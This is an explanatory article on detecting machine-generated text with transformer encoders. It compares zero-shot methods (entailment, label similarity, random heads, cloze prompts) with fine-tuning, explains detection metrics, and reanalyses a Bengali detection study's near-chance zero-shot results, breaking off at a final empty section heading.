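# Zero-shot and fine-tuned transformer classifiers for detecting machine-generated text

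## The detection task, the models and the meanings of "zero-shot"

Machine-generated text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Researchers usually treat it as binary classification, in which a program called a detector labels the text "human" or "machine". Its uses include finding fake product reviews, automated disinformation and chatbot-written student essays.

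Many detectors build on an encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and does not write text. Multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa are encoders that each cover about a hundred languages. How well encoders detect machine-generated text depends heavily on training. *Detecting AI-Generated Paraphrases in Bengali* (Islam, Samu and colleagues, 2025) tested five encoders on Bengali sentences, half written by people and half paraphrased by the language model GPT-3.5. Without training on labelled examples, all five got about 50 percent right, no better than chance. After such training, known as fine-tuning, three reached about 91 percent.

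"Machine-generated" text here means text output by a language model, called the generator. In *Machine Generated Text*, Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022) include any natural-language text that a machine produced, modified or extended. The Bengali paraphrases fit that definition even though a person wrote each original.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Attempts to detect computer-written text are older than today's models, but most current methods go back to 2019. That year, OpenAI held back the largest version of its text-writing model GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for months because it feared abuse. But four months after GPT-2 first appeared, according to Crothers and colleagues, other researchers published Grover, a model of the same size that could both write fake news and detect it.

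*Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020) already divided the detectors of that period into "zero-shot" and fine-tuned ones. One zero-shot baseline classified a text by comparing its total log-probability under GPT-2 with a threshold. It did worse than logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs. GLTR, a tool that displays how predictable each word is to a language model, raised the accuracy of untrained human readers from 54 to 72 percent. The best results came from fine-tuning. OpenAI's detector, built on the English encoder RoBERTa, recognised web pages generated by the largest GPT-2 with about 95 percent accuracy.

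ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made a far stronger text generator available through a simple web page, and schools and publishers, not just research groups, now needed detectors. OpenAI released a new detector in 2023, a fine-tuned GPT model, and then took it offline. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) attributes the withdrawal to the detector's high rate of false alarms.

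### Scores, thresholds and errors

Nearly every detector computes a score. Ghosal and colleagues write the detector as a function D that takes a text s and returns a number D(s). The detector labels the text "machine" if D(s) is at least a threshold δ, and "human" otherwise. A detector can therefore fail because its scores are no higher for machine texts than for human ones, or because the scores are informative but the threshold is in the wrong place.

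The usual metrics differ in which of these failures they pick up. Suppose a detector reads 100 human and 100 machine texts and gives each one of four scores, which it offers as the probability that a machine wrote the text:

| Score | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 5 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 80 machine texts and 10 human ones. Machine text is the positive class, so these are 80 true positives and 10 false positives. The 20 machine texts it misses are false negatives, and the 90 human texts it doesn't flag are true negatives.

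| Metric | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all texts with the right label | 170/200 = 85% |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are machine-generated | 80/90 = 88.9% |
| Recall, or true-positive rate (TPR) | Share of machine texts flagged | 80/100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of human texts flagged | 10/100 = 10% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 84.2% |
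| Macro F1 | Mean of the F1 for "machine" and the F1 for "human" | 85.0% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting half | 0.91 |
| Brier score | Mean squared gap between the score and the truth (1 for machine, 0 for human); lower is better | 0.116 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | Share of machine texts caught when the threshold flags 1% of human texts | 50% |

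F1 can be misleading. A detector that flags all 200 texts has a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent, so its F1 is 66.7 percent even though it does not distinguish between texts. A detector that flags none has an F1 of zero. Both are constant predictors, classifiers that give nearly every text the same label, and both have an accuracy of 50 percent and a macro F1 of 33.3 percent.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every threshold) depends only on the order of the scores. The example contains 10,000 pairs of one machine and one human text. The machine text scores higher in 8,550 of them and ties in 1,070. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (8,550 + 535)/10,000, or about 0.91. Halving every score would leave the order and the AUROC unchanged, but no text would reach 0.5 any more and accuracy would drop to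 50 percent. The Brier score would change, because it treats the scores as probabilities. A detector that gives every text a score of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

To measure TPR at 1% FPR, the threshold in the example has to rise to between 0.7 and 0.9, where it flags only one human text. The detector then misses half of the machine texts. This TPR of 50 percent is much lower than the accuracy of 85 percent, but it is more relevant where a false accusation would do serious harm.

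The texts themselves limit how high AUROC can go. Ghosal and colleagues give a bound that Sadasivan and colleagues derived in 2023:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between human and machine writing. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts, and it ranges from 0 if the sources are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.5, even a perfect detector cannot exceed an AUROC of 0.875. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that this limit approaches 1 as the detector receives more independent samples from one source, unless human and machine writing are exactly alike.

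### What an encoder learns before and during fine-tuning

An encoder is first pretrained on large amounts of unlabeled text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) established the usual method in *BERT*. They picked 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random, replaced most of these with a blank, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, used the same method to train XLM-RoBERTa on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages. Its larger version has 550 million parameters, which all the languages share. When Conneau and colleagues increased the number of languages sharing a model of fixed size from 7 to 100, average accuracy on a cross-lingual inference test fell from 71.8 to 67.7 percent.

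The DeBERTaV3 family is pretrained on a different task, replaced-token detection. A small auxiliary network fills blanks in a text with plausible guesses, and the main network marks every token as original or replaced. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) also trains a multilingual version, mDeBERTa, this way. The task resembles machine-text detection in that a model generates the replacements, but the main network learns to judge single tokens against their surroundings. Neither replaced-token detection nor filling in blanks uses labels for who wrote a passage.

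Text-writing models such as GPT-2 learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, so they can continue a text indefinitely. They also assign a probability to each token in reading order, and some detectors use these probabilities. Encoders read in both directions at once and cannot write. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) say in *mmBERT* that encoders lost popularity because of this limitation but are still often used for classification, where they do better than text-writing models of the same size. They are also small, typically under a billion parameters. The base version of the paper's own encoder, mmBERT, has 307 million parameters, and the model was trained on text in more than 1,800 languages.

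To get a label out of an encoder, the usual method adds a classification head. BERT puts a special marker token in front of each text, and the vector C that the last layer computes at that position stands for the whole text. The head is a small matrix of weights W that turns C into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(C·Wᵀ)

For two classes and BERT's larger version, whose vectors have 1,024 entries, the head's weight matrix W holds 2,048 numbers, compared with 340 million in the encoder. A new head starts from random values, so its labels are meaningless until it is trained. Devlin and colleagues also warn that C, the head's input vector, is not a meaningful representation of a sentence without fine-tuning.

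Fine-tuning trains a model on labelled examples, here human and machine texts. It repeatedly compares the predicted probabilities with the true labels and adjusts the weights of the whole encoder and the head to reduce the error. A linear probe needs less compute because it leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on the vectors it produces.

### Four uses of "zero-shot"

Researchers use "zero-shot" for four different arrangements. The word suggests that a detector works without labelled examples, but in one of these arrangements the detector has been given thousands of them.

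| What the author calls zero-shot | Source of the score | Weights that have seen labelled human and machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| An encoder matched to label descriptions | The fit between the text and a phrase such as "AI-generated" | None |
| Token statistics | The probabilities a language model gives to the text's tokens | None |
| A chat model asked in a prompt | The model's answer | None that the user trained; the developer's data is usually unknown |
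| A trained detector on new material | The detector's classification head | All of them |

Matching texts to label descriptions comes from general text classification. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) defines a zero-shot classifier as one developed without any labelled data for the target labels. Its method uses a model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, to predict whether a statement about the label follows from the text. The NLI model is trained on labelled data, but the labels are for pairs of sentences. Islam and colleagues used this method for two of their Bengali encoders, and for the other three compared the vector of the text with the vectors of two label descriptions. Both procedures can be called zero-shot encoder classification.

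*DetectGPT* (2023) uses "zero-shot" in a different sense, because it assumes no access to human-written or generated samples. In this statistical method, a language model called the scoring model rates how probable a text is, and the detector compares a statistic of those ratings with a threshold. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) gets a similar statistic from a single pass through the model. Binoculars, as *DivScore* (2025) describes it, contrasts how predictable a text is to two closely related models. None of these methods changes the models' weights, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and *C-ReD* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese texts, notes that zero-shot methods typically use labelled data for calibration. The GPT-2 baseline of 2019 also used labelled data, which it needed to compute the average likelihoods of machine and human texts. It called a text machine-generated if its likelihood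 was closer to the machine average.

A chat model can be asked directly whether a text is AI-generated, without further training. *AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models* (2023) put this question to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, using 50 human-written and 50 AI-generated texts per comparison. ChatGPT and Bard recognised their own output with high accuracy, but Bard and Claude could not recognise ChatGPT's. Outsiders cannot easily rule out that such a model was trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing.

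The remaining use of "zero-shot" concerns transfer. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, fine-tuned a separate copy of the encoder ELECTRA on text from each of 13 generators and then tested it on the others. "Zero-shot" here means that the training data included no examples from the new generator. Similarly, He and colleagues report "zero-shot cross-lingual" accuracy for mDeBERTa after fine-tuning it for the task in English and testing it in other languages. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* probably uses the term most loosely. It lists OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors under the heading "zero-shot", although it says in the same passage that OpenAI trained them on human and AI-generated texts. Their AUROC there rises from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the texts get longer, but this is not evidence of what an encoder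 that hasn't been trained for detection can do.

Recent benchmarks mostly compare fine-tuned detectors with token statistics and similar training-free methods. On Telugu text in *IndicDetect* (2026), the best zero-shot method averages 76.3 and fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa 96.1. On Wikipedia editing tasks in *TSM-Bench* (2026), zero-shot methods average at most 64.7 percent accuracy, and trained detectors average between 79.7 and 91.8 percent on most tasks. Fine-tuning does better in both benchmarks. The 76.3 for Telugu does not contradict the 50 percent for Bengali, because "zero-shot" refers to unrelated methods in the two cases. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which covers five domains of Chinese text, finds that the same domains stay hard for token-statistic detectors whatever the mix of human and machine writing, while the weakest domain for trained detectors changes from one setting to the next. The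 paper attributes this to token-statistic detectors using shared probability signals, while trained detectors use a boundary that depends on their training texts.

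## Getting a prediction from an encoder that has not been trained for the task

An encoder outputs vectors, so a user cannot ask it a question as they would a chat model. Four procedures turn its output into a choice between "human" and "machine" without labelled examples. Each is used below to classify the sentence "The museum reopened in May after two years of repairs." The scores are illustrative, but the calculations are the ones the procedures use.

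### Entailment

This method needs an encoder that has already been fine-tuned on natural language inference (NLI). Its classification head takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and scores three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), neutral and contradiction.

Yin and colleagues reuse the encoder for other tasks by rewriting each label as a hypothesis. Applied to authorship, the steps are:

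1. The user writes a template with a gap, "This text was written by {}", and two labels that fit the gap, "a machine" and "a person".
2. The software joins the museum sentence (the premise) and "This text was written by a machine" (the hypothesis) into one input, with a separator between them. The encoder reads the two together.
3. The head computes its three scores for this pair.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 with "This text was written by a person".
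5. It applies the softmax function to the two entailment scores and picks the label with the higher result.

Suppose the head produces these scores:

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| This text was written by a machine | −1.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| This text was written by a person | −0.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Step 5 then gives

p(machine) = e^(−1.2) / (e^(−1.2) + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.40

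and the answer is "a person", with 0.60. That number is only a share between two labels. In the table, "neutral" has the highest score for both hypotheses, which means that neither follows from the sentence. A softmax over all three scores in each row would put the probability of entailment at about 3 percent for "a machine" and 5 percent for "a person". The normalisation in step 5 hides this, because the two results have to add up to 1.

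Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, a benchmark of zero-shot text classifiers, keeps the other two scores in the calculation when a model has all three. The score for a label is

s = E − log(e^N + e^C)

where E, N and C are the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction. This is the log-odds of entailment against the other two outcomes together. For the museum sentence it comes to −3.49 for "a machine" and −3.04 for "a person", so the answer stays the same, but both values are visibly low.

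The zero-shot pipeline in Hugging Face's Transformers software library automates these steps, and Islam and colleagues used it for their two NLI encoders. Hugging Face's *Zero-Shot Classification* specification lists the inputs as the text, the candidate labels and, optionally, a template and the multi_label setting. With multi_label off, the pipeline normalises across the labels as in step 5. With it on, the pipeline compares entailment with contradiction for each label separately, which gives the museum sentence 0.11 for "a machine" and 0.18 for "a person". These scores don't have to add up to 1, and both can be high. In *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, a user reported many scores above 0.9 with this setting. The reply recommended normalising across labels where possible, because picking the right label from a list is easier than judging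 each label by its name alone. Another reply in the thread recommended fine-tuning a model instead for anyone with a good set of labelled data, saying this gives better results with less computation.

The template matters because the encoder processes the hypothesis as an ordinary sentence. RubyDoc.info's *Informers::ZeroShotClassificationPipeline*, which documents a Ruby version of the tool, gives the default template as "This example is {}." With the label "human", this becomes "This example is human", which does not clearly mean that a human wrote the text.

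The wording of the label can matter even more. Yin and colleagues used a BERT model to sort questions from Yahoo's question-and-answer site into ten topics. The model had been fine-tuned on MNLI, a large NLI dataset. It got 43.4 percent right when the hypothesis contained the topic's name, such as "sports", but only 17.2 percent when it contained the dictionary definition ("an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition"). A more precise label can therefore be less accurate, and a user without labelled examples cannot find out which wording works best.

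With a multilingual encoder, the user also has to choose the language of the labels, which need not match the language of the text. The Hugging Face page for a version of XLM-RoBERTa fine-tuned on NLI shows a Russian sentence that means "Who are you voting for in 2020?" with three English labels. The model assigns "politics" a score of 0.905, "Europe" 0.057 and "public health" 0.038.

### Label similarity

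Label similarity works with any encoder, including one that has had no training beyond pretraining. The encoder splits the museum sentence into n tokens and outputs a vector h for each. The software averages these vectors, a step called mean pooling, to get one vector for the whole sentence:

v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

It does the same with a description of each label, for instance "a text written by a machine" and "a text written by a person". Then it measures how closely the sentence's vector v points in the same direction as each label's vector u. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

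cos(v, u) = (v · u) / (|v| |u|)

The prediction is the label whose vector has the higher cosine with the sentence's vector. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the museum sentence has the vector (3, 4), the machine label (4, 3) and the person label (5, 12), the cosines are 24/25 = 0.960 for "machine" and 63/65 = 0.969 for "person", so the prediction is "person" by a margin of 0.009.

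A cosine lies between −1 and 1 and is not a probability. Users who need a probability, for example to compute a Brier score, can apply a softmax to the two cosines. Here it gives "machine" 0.498. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so neither softmax value can exceed about 0.88, however well the text fits one of the labels. Dividing both cosines by 0.01 before the softmax would change the 0.498 to 0.28 without changing the predicted label. The method's apparent confidence therefore depends on a constant that the user picks.

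Studies also differ in how they reduce a text to one vector. Islam and colleagues averaged the vectors from the last layer (mean pooling). For plain encoders, Aarab instead takes the vector of the special token at the start of the text, a vector that Devlin and colleagues call unreliable without fine-tuning. Islam and colleagues also wrote their label descriptions in Bengali, the language of the texts they classified.

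Embedding models use the same procedure, but they are usually encoders trained further on pairs of related texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They are also fast, because the software computes the label vectors once and then runs the model once per text, while the entailment method needs a run for every combination of text and label.

### A new classification head

Researchers often follow the third procedure by accident, because the software allows it. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the command that loads an encoder for classification discards BERT's pretrained head and replaces it with a randomly initialised one. The command also displays a warning, which the documentation tells users not to worry about because they are about to fine-tune the model. But the model will run without fine-tuning, and some papers appear to report its output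 as a "zero-shot" result.

For the museum sentence, the encoder computes its usual vector for the whole text, and the head multiplies it by random weights. This might give a score of −0.05 for class 0 and 0.03 for class 1, which the softmax turns into 0.48 and 0.52. If the user has decided that class 1 stands for "machine", the sentence counts as machine-generated. Loading the model again draws new random weights for the head, and the scores might now be 0.06 and −0.02. Class 1 then gets 0.48, so the same sentence counts as human-written.

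Yin and colleagues point out that conventional classifiers convert labels to index numbers and so cannot use their meaning. Only training ties each number to examples. The user has no template to write or labels to word here, and chooses only the seed of the random number generator, usually without knowing it.

A recent example is probably *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (Rehman and Islam, 2026). Rehman and Islam test DeBERTa-v3 on 11,708 English texts and report a "zero-shot, no fine-tuning" accuracy of 50.00 percent, with a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 0.667, so the model labeled every text machine-generated. They say it has the same architecture as their fine-tuned detector, which includes a classification head, so the head was most likely random. They conclude that DeBERTa's pretrained representations are not enough for reliable detection. That may be true, but this test can't show it, because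 a random head can do just as badly even when the vectors separate human from machine texts perfectly.

### Filling in a blank

BERT and XLM-RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, and the head they used for this still works afterwards. Schick and Schütze turned it into a classifier in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020). Their method has two parts. A pattern P turns the text into a phrase with exactly one blank, and a verbalizer v maps each label to one word in the model's vocabulary. For the museum sentence, the pattern could produce

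"The museum reopened in May after two years of repairs. This text was written by a ____."

and the verbalizer could map the labels to "machine" and "human". The head gives every word in the vocabulary a raw score M for the blank, and the software looks up the scores of the two label words. *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2020) derives the probability of each label from the score of its word, which amounts to a softmax over the label words:

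q(y | x) = e^M(v(y) | P(x)) / Σ e^M(v(y′) | P(x))

Here x is the text, y is the label in question, and the sum runs over all the labels y′.

Suppose the model gives "machine" a probability of 0.002 in this blank and "human" 0.006. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.25 and 0.75, so the prediction is "human". The other 99.2 percent of the probability belongs to the rest of the vocabulary, including words such as "journalist" and "friend", and is left out of the calculation. If "human" is generally the more usual word after "written by a", the result is also biased toward "human" for every text.

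Schick and Schütze developed the method for users with a few labelled examples, but it also works with none. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) explains the zero-shot version with the sentence "I love this movie." and the label words "good" and "bad", where the word in the blank sums up the text. Authorship is harder to express this way. *Automatically Identifying Words* requires that a label word fit the blank if and only if its label is correct, and it is not obvious that any word meets this condition for machine-generated text.

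Each label also has to be a single token. That rules out "machine-generated" in most vocabularies, and in a language such as Bengali even a short word may take up several tokens. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) trains the blank-filling head further on instructions so that the encoder can handle many kinds of task without examples, but it still requires one-token answers because an encoder fills all its blanks in a single pass. The method doesn't transfer directly to mDeBERTa, whose main network was trained to detect replaced tokens rather than fill blanks.

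### Results where the labels describe content

Researchers developed these methods, apart from the random head, for labels that describe what a text is about or what it expresses. Yin and colleagues distinguish two tests. In the easier one, the classifier trains on examples of some labels and then chooses from all of them. In the harder one, which they call "label-fully-unseen", it gets no labelled examples.

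Yin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on five of the ten Yahoo topics at a time. With one set of five, it got 72.6 percent right on the topics it had trained on and 44.3 percent on the rest. With the other set, it got 80.6 and 34.9 percent. With all ten topics unseen, a combination of three NLI models got 45.7 percent right, against 10 percent for always naming the same topic. On nine emotions plus "none", the combination had a weighted F1 of 25.2, against 5.9 for always giving the most common answer. On a set of emergency needs such as shelter or medical help, it scored 38.0 against 11.0. Concrete needs like "water" and "food" were easier to recognise than "infrastructure" or "regime change", partly, Yin and colleagues suggest, because those labels are more abstract.

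So the entailment method finds a modest signal. Training a model on something closer to the task can work better. A BERT model that learned to match Wikipedia articles with their categories got 52.1 percent of the Yahoo topics right, more than any of the NLI models, but it did worse than their combination on emotions and emergency needs.

Aarab's benchmark measures the progress since then by testing 38 models on 22 English datasets under the label-fully-unseen rule. Every model gets the same label descriptions, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive". The table gives the macro F1 for the three plain encoders, which use label similarity, and for the best model of each other type. Rerankers are models built for search engines to rate how relevant a document is to a query. Here the text is the query and the label descriptions are the documents.

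| Model | Type | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All 22 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Plain encoder | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Plain encoder | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| ModernBERT-large | Plain encoder | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large after NLI training | NLI encoder | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
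| GTE-large-en-v1.5 | Embedding model | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | Chat model | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Reranker | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The best score, 0.72, comes from Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which is a text-writing model with 8 billion parameters, not an encoder. It rates a label by comparing its scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word, much as the fill-in-the-blank method compares two label words. The highest score among encoders is 0.62. All of these scores may be somewhat too high, since Aarab could not rule out that some models' pretraining data included the public datasets.

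Plain encoders do badly even on easy tasks. When classifying Amazon product reviews and IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, DeBERTa-v3-large has a macro F1 of 0.33 on both, the same as a constant predictor on a balanced test. After NLI training, the same encoder scores 0.93 on both. The plain encoders in the Bengali study, which scored near chance on authorship, may therefore have failed because of the procedure used to get predictions from them.

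The better models' success may not carry over to authorship either. BTZSC covers topic, sentiment, intent and emotion, and none of its datasets has labels for who wrote the text. The closest is probably TrueTeacher, whose labels show whether a machine-written summary agrees with the news article it summarises. No model scores above 0.58 on it, and Qwen3-Reranker-8B, the best model overall, scores 0.36.

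## Reading a result near 50 percent: five encoders on Bengali text

Islam and colleagues report enough metrics to infer roughly how each of their five encoders classified the Bengali texts before and after fine-tuning. Models with almost the same accuracy classified the texts very differently.

### The data and the results

The texts come from BanglaTextDistinguish, an existing dataset of 3,322 Bengali sentences from newspapers, textbooks and social media, each with a paraphrase by GPT-3.5. The texts average about 44 words, but lengths vary a lot, and roughly one in six has fewer than 20. After removing duplicates and empty entries, Islam and colleagues had 6,640 texts. They used 60 percent for training, 20 percent for validation (deciding when to stop training) and 20 percent for testing, with equal shares of human and machine texts in each set.

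For the zero-shot test, the researchers used the entailment method with versions of XLM-RoBERTa-large and mDeBERTa-v3-base already trained on NLI. They used label similarity with the other three encoders: BanglaBERT (Bengali only), IndicBERT (12 Indian languages) and multilingual BERT. For the second test, they added a classification head to each of the five encoders and fine-tuned them on the training set, using one consumer graphics card.

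All figures in the table are percentages.

| Encoder | Use | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | Zero-shot, entailment | 49.02 | 22.02 | 30.13 | 49.03 |
| mDeBERTa | Zero-shot, entailment | 49.17 | 6.33 | 11.07 | 45.61 |
| BanglaBERT | Zero-shot, label similarity | 50.04 | 99.55 | 66.57 | 55.74 |
| IndicBERT | Zero-shot, label similarity | 50.34 | 92.47 | 65.04 | 46.22 |
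| Multilingual BERT | Zero-shot, label similarity | 50.26 | 99.70 | 66.70 | 58.06 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 91.50 | 86.75 | 91.07 | 96.87 |
| mDeBERTa | Fine-tuned | 91.35 | 88.25 | 91.06 | 96.39 |
| BanglaBERT | Fine-tuned | 88.26 | 85.09 | 87.87 | 94.53 |
| IndicBERT | Fine-tuned | 74.25 | 66.42 | 72.06 | 79.67 |
| Multilingual BERT | Fine-tuned | 90.82 | 90.96 | 90.83 | 96.77 |

Fine-tuning raised XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy by 42 points and IndicBERT's by 24. Some of the differences between human and machine texts are easy to detect even without a transformer. The dataset's creators trained a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, which reached 77.0 percent accuracy, more than the fine-tuned IndicBERT. Their best model, which combined a support vector machine with an older type of neural network, reached 82.8 percent. They may have split the data differently, so a gap of a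 few points between their results and the encoders' is weak evidence that one classifier is better. But a lack of detectable differences between the texts can't explain why the zero-shot encoders scored near 50 percent.

### Why a constant predictor gets half the texts right

Suppose a test has n machine texts and n human texts. A detector gets n · TPR of the machine texts right and n · (1 − FPR) of the human ones, where TPR and FPR are its true-positive and false-positive rates. Its accuracy is therefore

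accuracy = (n · TPR + n · (1 − FPR)) / 2n = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

Accuracy therefore exceeds 50 percent by half the difference between the two rates. It is 50 percent for a detector that labels every text "machine" (TPR and FPR both 1) or every text "human" (both 0). It also averages 50 percent for a detector that flags a random 23 percent of texts, because both rates then average 0.23.

An accuracy near 50 percent on a balanced test shows only that the detector flags human and machine texts at about the same rate. It doesn't show that the detector guesses at random on each text, or even that its labels are uninformative. A detector that classified every newspaper sentence correctly and every social media sentence incorrectly would also score 50 percent if the test had equal numbers of both.

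The derivation depends on the balance between the classes. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, point out that a classifier that always names the larger class has an accuracy equal to that class's share of the test set. If 90 percent of the texts are human-written, always answering "human" is 90 percent accurate, while tossing a fair coin for each text still averages 50 percent.

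### The counts behind the percentages

The counts in this section are reconstructions from the study's rounded percentages. For the zero-shot XLM-RoBERTa, a recall of 22.02 percent fits 146 out of 663 machine texts. Its precision was 47.71 percent, so it must have flagged about 146 / 0.4771 = 306 texts, including 160 human ones. If the test had 665 human texts, the model labelled the other 505 correctly, and the accuracy comes to (146 + 505) / 1,328 = 49.02 percent, exactly the published figure. The same method gives these counts for the other models:

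| Encoder | Machine texts flagged, zero-shot | Human texts flagged, zero-shot | Machine texts flagged, fine-tuned | Human texts flagged, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 146 of 663 | 160 of 665 | 576 of 664 | 25 of 665 |
| mDeBERTa | 42 of 663 | 54 of 665 | 586 of 664 | 37 of 665 |
| BanglaBERT | 661 of 664 | 661 of 665 | 565 of 664 | 57 of 665 |
| IndicBERT | 614 of 664 | 610 of 665 | 441 of 664 | 119 of 664 |
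| Multilingual BERT | 662 of 664 | 659 of 665 | 604 of 664 | 62 of 665 |

Some results fit best with a test set of 1,328 texts, and others with 1,329. A fifth of the 6,640 texts left after the clean-up is 1,328, and a fifth of the original 6,644 is about 1,329, so Islam and colleagues may have tested some models on data from before the clean-up. The difference is too small to affect the results.

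Without fine-tuning, multilingual BERT classified only eight texts as human, six of them correctly, and BanglaBERT classified only seven as human. Both were effectively constant predictors of "machine", and IndicBERT came close. mDeBERTa nearly always predicted "human", flagging only 96 texts as machine-generated. Only XLM-RoBERTa predicted both labels fairly often, and it flagged a slightly larger share of the human texts (24.1 percent) than of the machine texts (22.0 percent). The direction of the bias seems to be related to the procedure, since both encoders that used entailment leaned toward "human" and all three that used label similarity leaned toward "machine".

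After fine-tuning, XLM-RoBERTa correctly flagged 576 machine texts, up from 146, and wrongly flagged 25 human texts, down from 160. Its TPR is 0.87 and its FPR is 0.04. The difference between these rates is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the human sentences and the paraphrases, so that distance is at least about 0.83, apart from sampling error.

The counts also distinguish fine-tuned models with similar accuracy. XLM-RoBERTa and multilingual BERT are less than one percentage point apart, but multilingual BERT caught 28 more machine texts and wrongly flagged 37 more human ones. A school that worries mostly about false accusations would prefer XLM-RoBERTa at these thresholds.

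### Why "always machine" gets an F1 of 66.7 percent

F1 can make the zero-shot results look more varied than they are. The scores run from 11 to 67 percent, and someone who saw only these might conclude that multilingual BERT is six times as good as mDeBERTa. In terms of counts, the formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP stands for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives. Always answering "machine" on a balanced test gives n true positives, n false positives and no false negatives, so F1 is 2n / 3n, or 66.7 percent. The true negatives don't appear in the formula, so the metric gives no credit for recognising a human text as human.

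The calculation works for any detector that ignores the text. If it flags a random share q of all texts, it can expect qn true positives, qn false positives and (1 − q)n false negatives. F1 is then approximately

F1 = 2q / (2q + 1)

This value rises with q, from 0 for a detector that flags nothing to two thirds for one that flags everything. The table uses the formula to compare each of the five zero-shot encoders with a random detector that flags the same share of texts.

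| Encoder | Share of all texts flagged | F1 of a random detector | F1 of the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 23.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| mDeBERTa | 7.2% | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| BanglaBERT | 99.5% | 66.5% | 66.6% |
| IndicBERT | 92.1% | 64.8% | 65.0% |
| Multilingual BERT | 99.4% | 66.5% | 66.7% |

No encoder differs from its random counterpart by more than 1.5 points. Almost all of the variation in F1 comes from how often the models label a text as machine-generated. XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa, which Islam and colleagues say "performed worst" in the zero-shot test, have much lower F1 scores largely because they mostly miss machine-generated texts, while the other three mislabel nearly every human-written text.

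Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 can produce this behaviour. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if a classifier gives every example the same score, calling everything positive maximises expected F1, however rare positives are. A developer who tunes a useless detector for F1 on balanced data will therefore get one that labels every text machine-generated, with an F1 of about 67 percent, which can be mistaken for modest success.

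One remedy is to compute F1 for both classes. If "human" is the positive class, multilingual BERT has 6 true positives, 2 false positives and 659 false negatives, so its F1 is 1.8 percent. Averaging this with the 66.7 percent for the machine-generated class gives 34.2 percent, the macro F1 that Islam and colleagues report. A classifier that always gives the same label gets 33.3 percent.

Chicco and Jurman recommend another metric, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts, including the true negatives (TN):

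MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The MCC runs from −1 to 1, and a coin toss scores 0 on average. In one of their examples, a classifier labels 47 of 50 sick people and 45 of 50 healthy people as sick. Its F1 is 0.66, but its accuracy is 0.52 and its MCC is 0.07. Based on the reconstructed counts, multilingual BERT has an MCC of 0.04 before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa has an MCC of 0.83.

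### How far chance alone can move the accuracy

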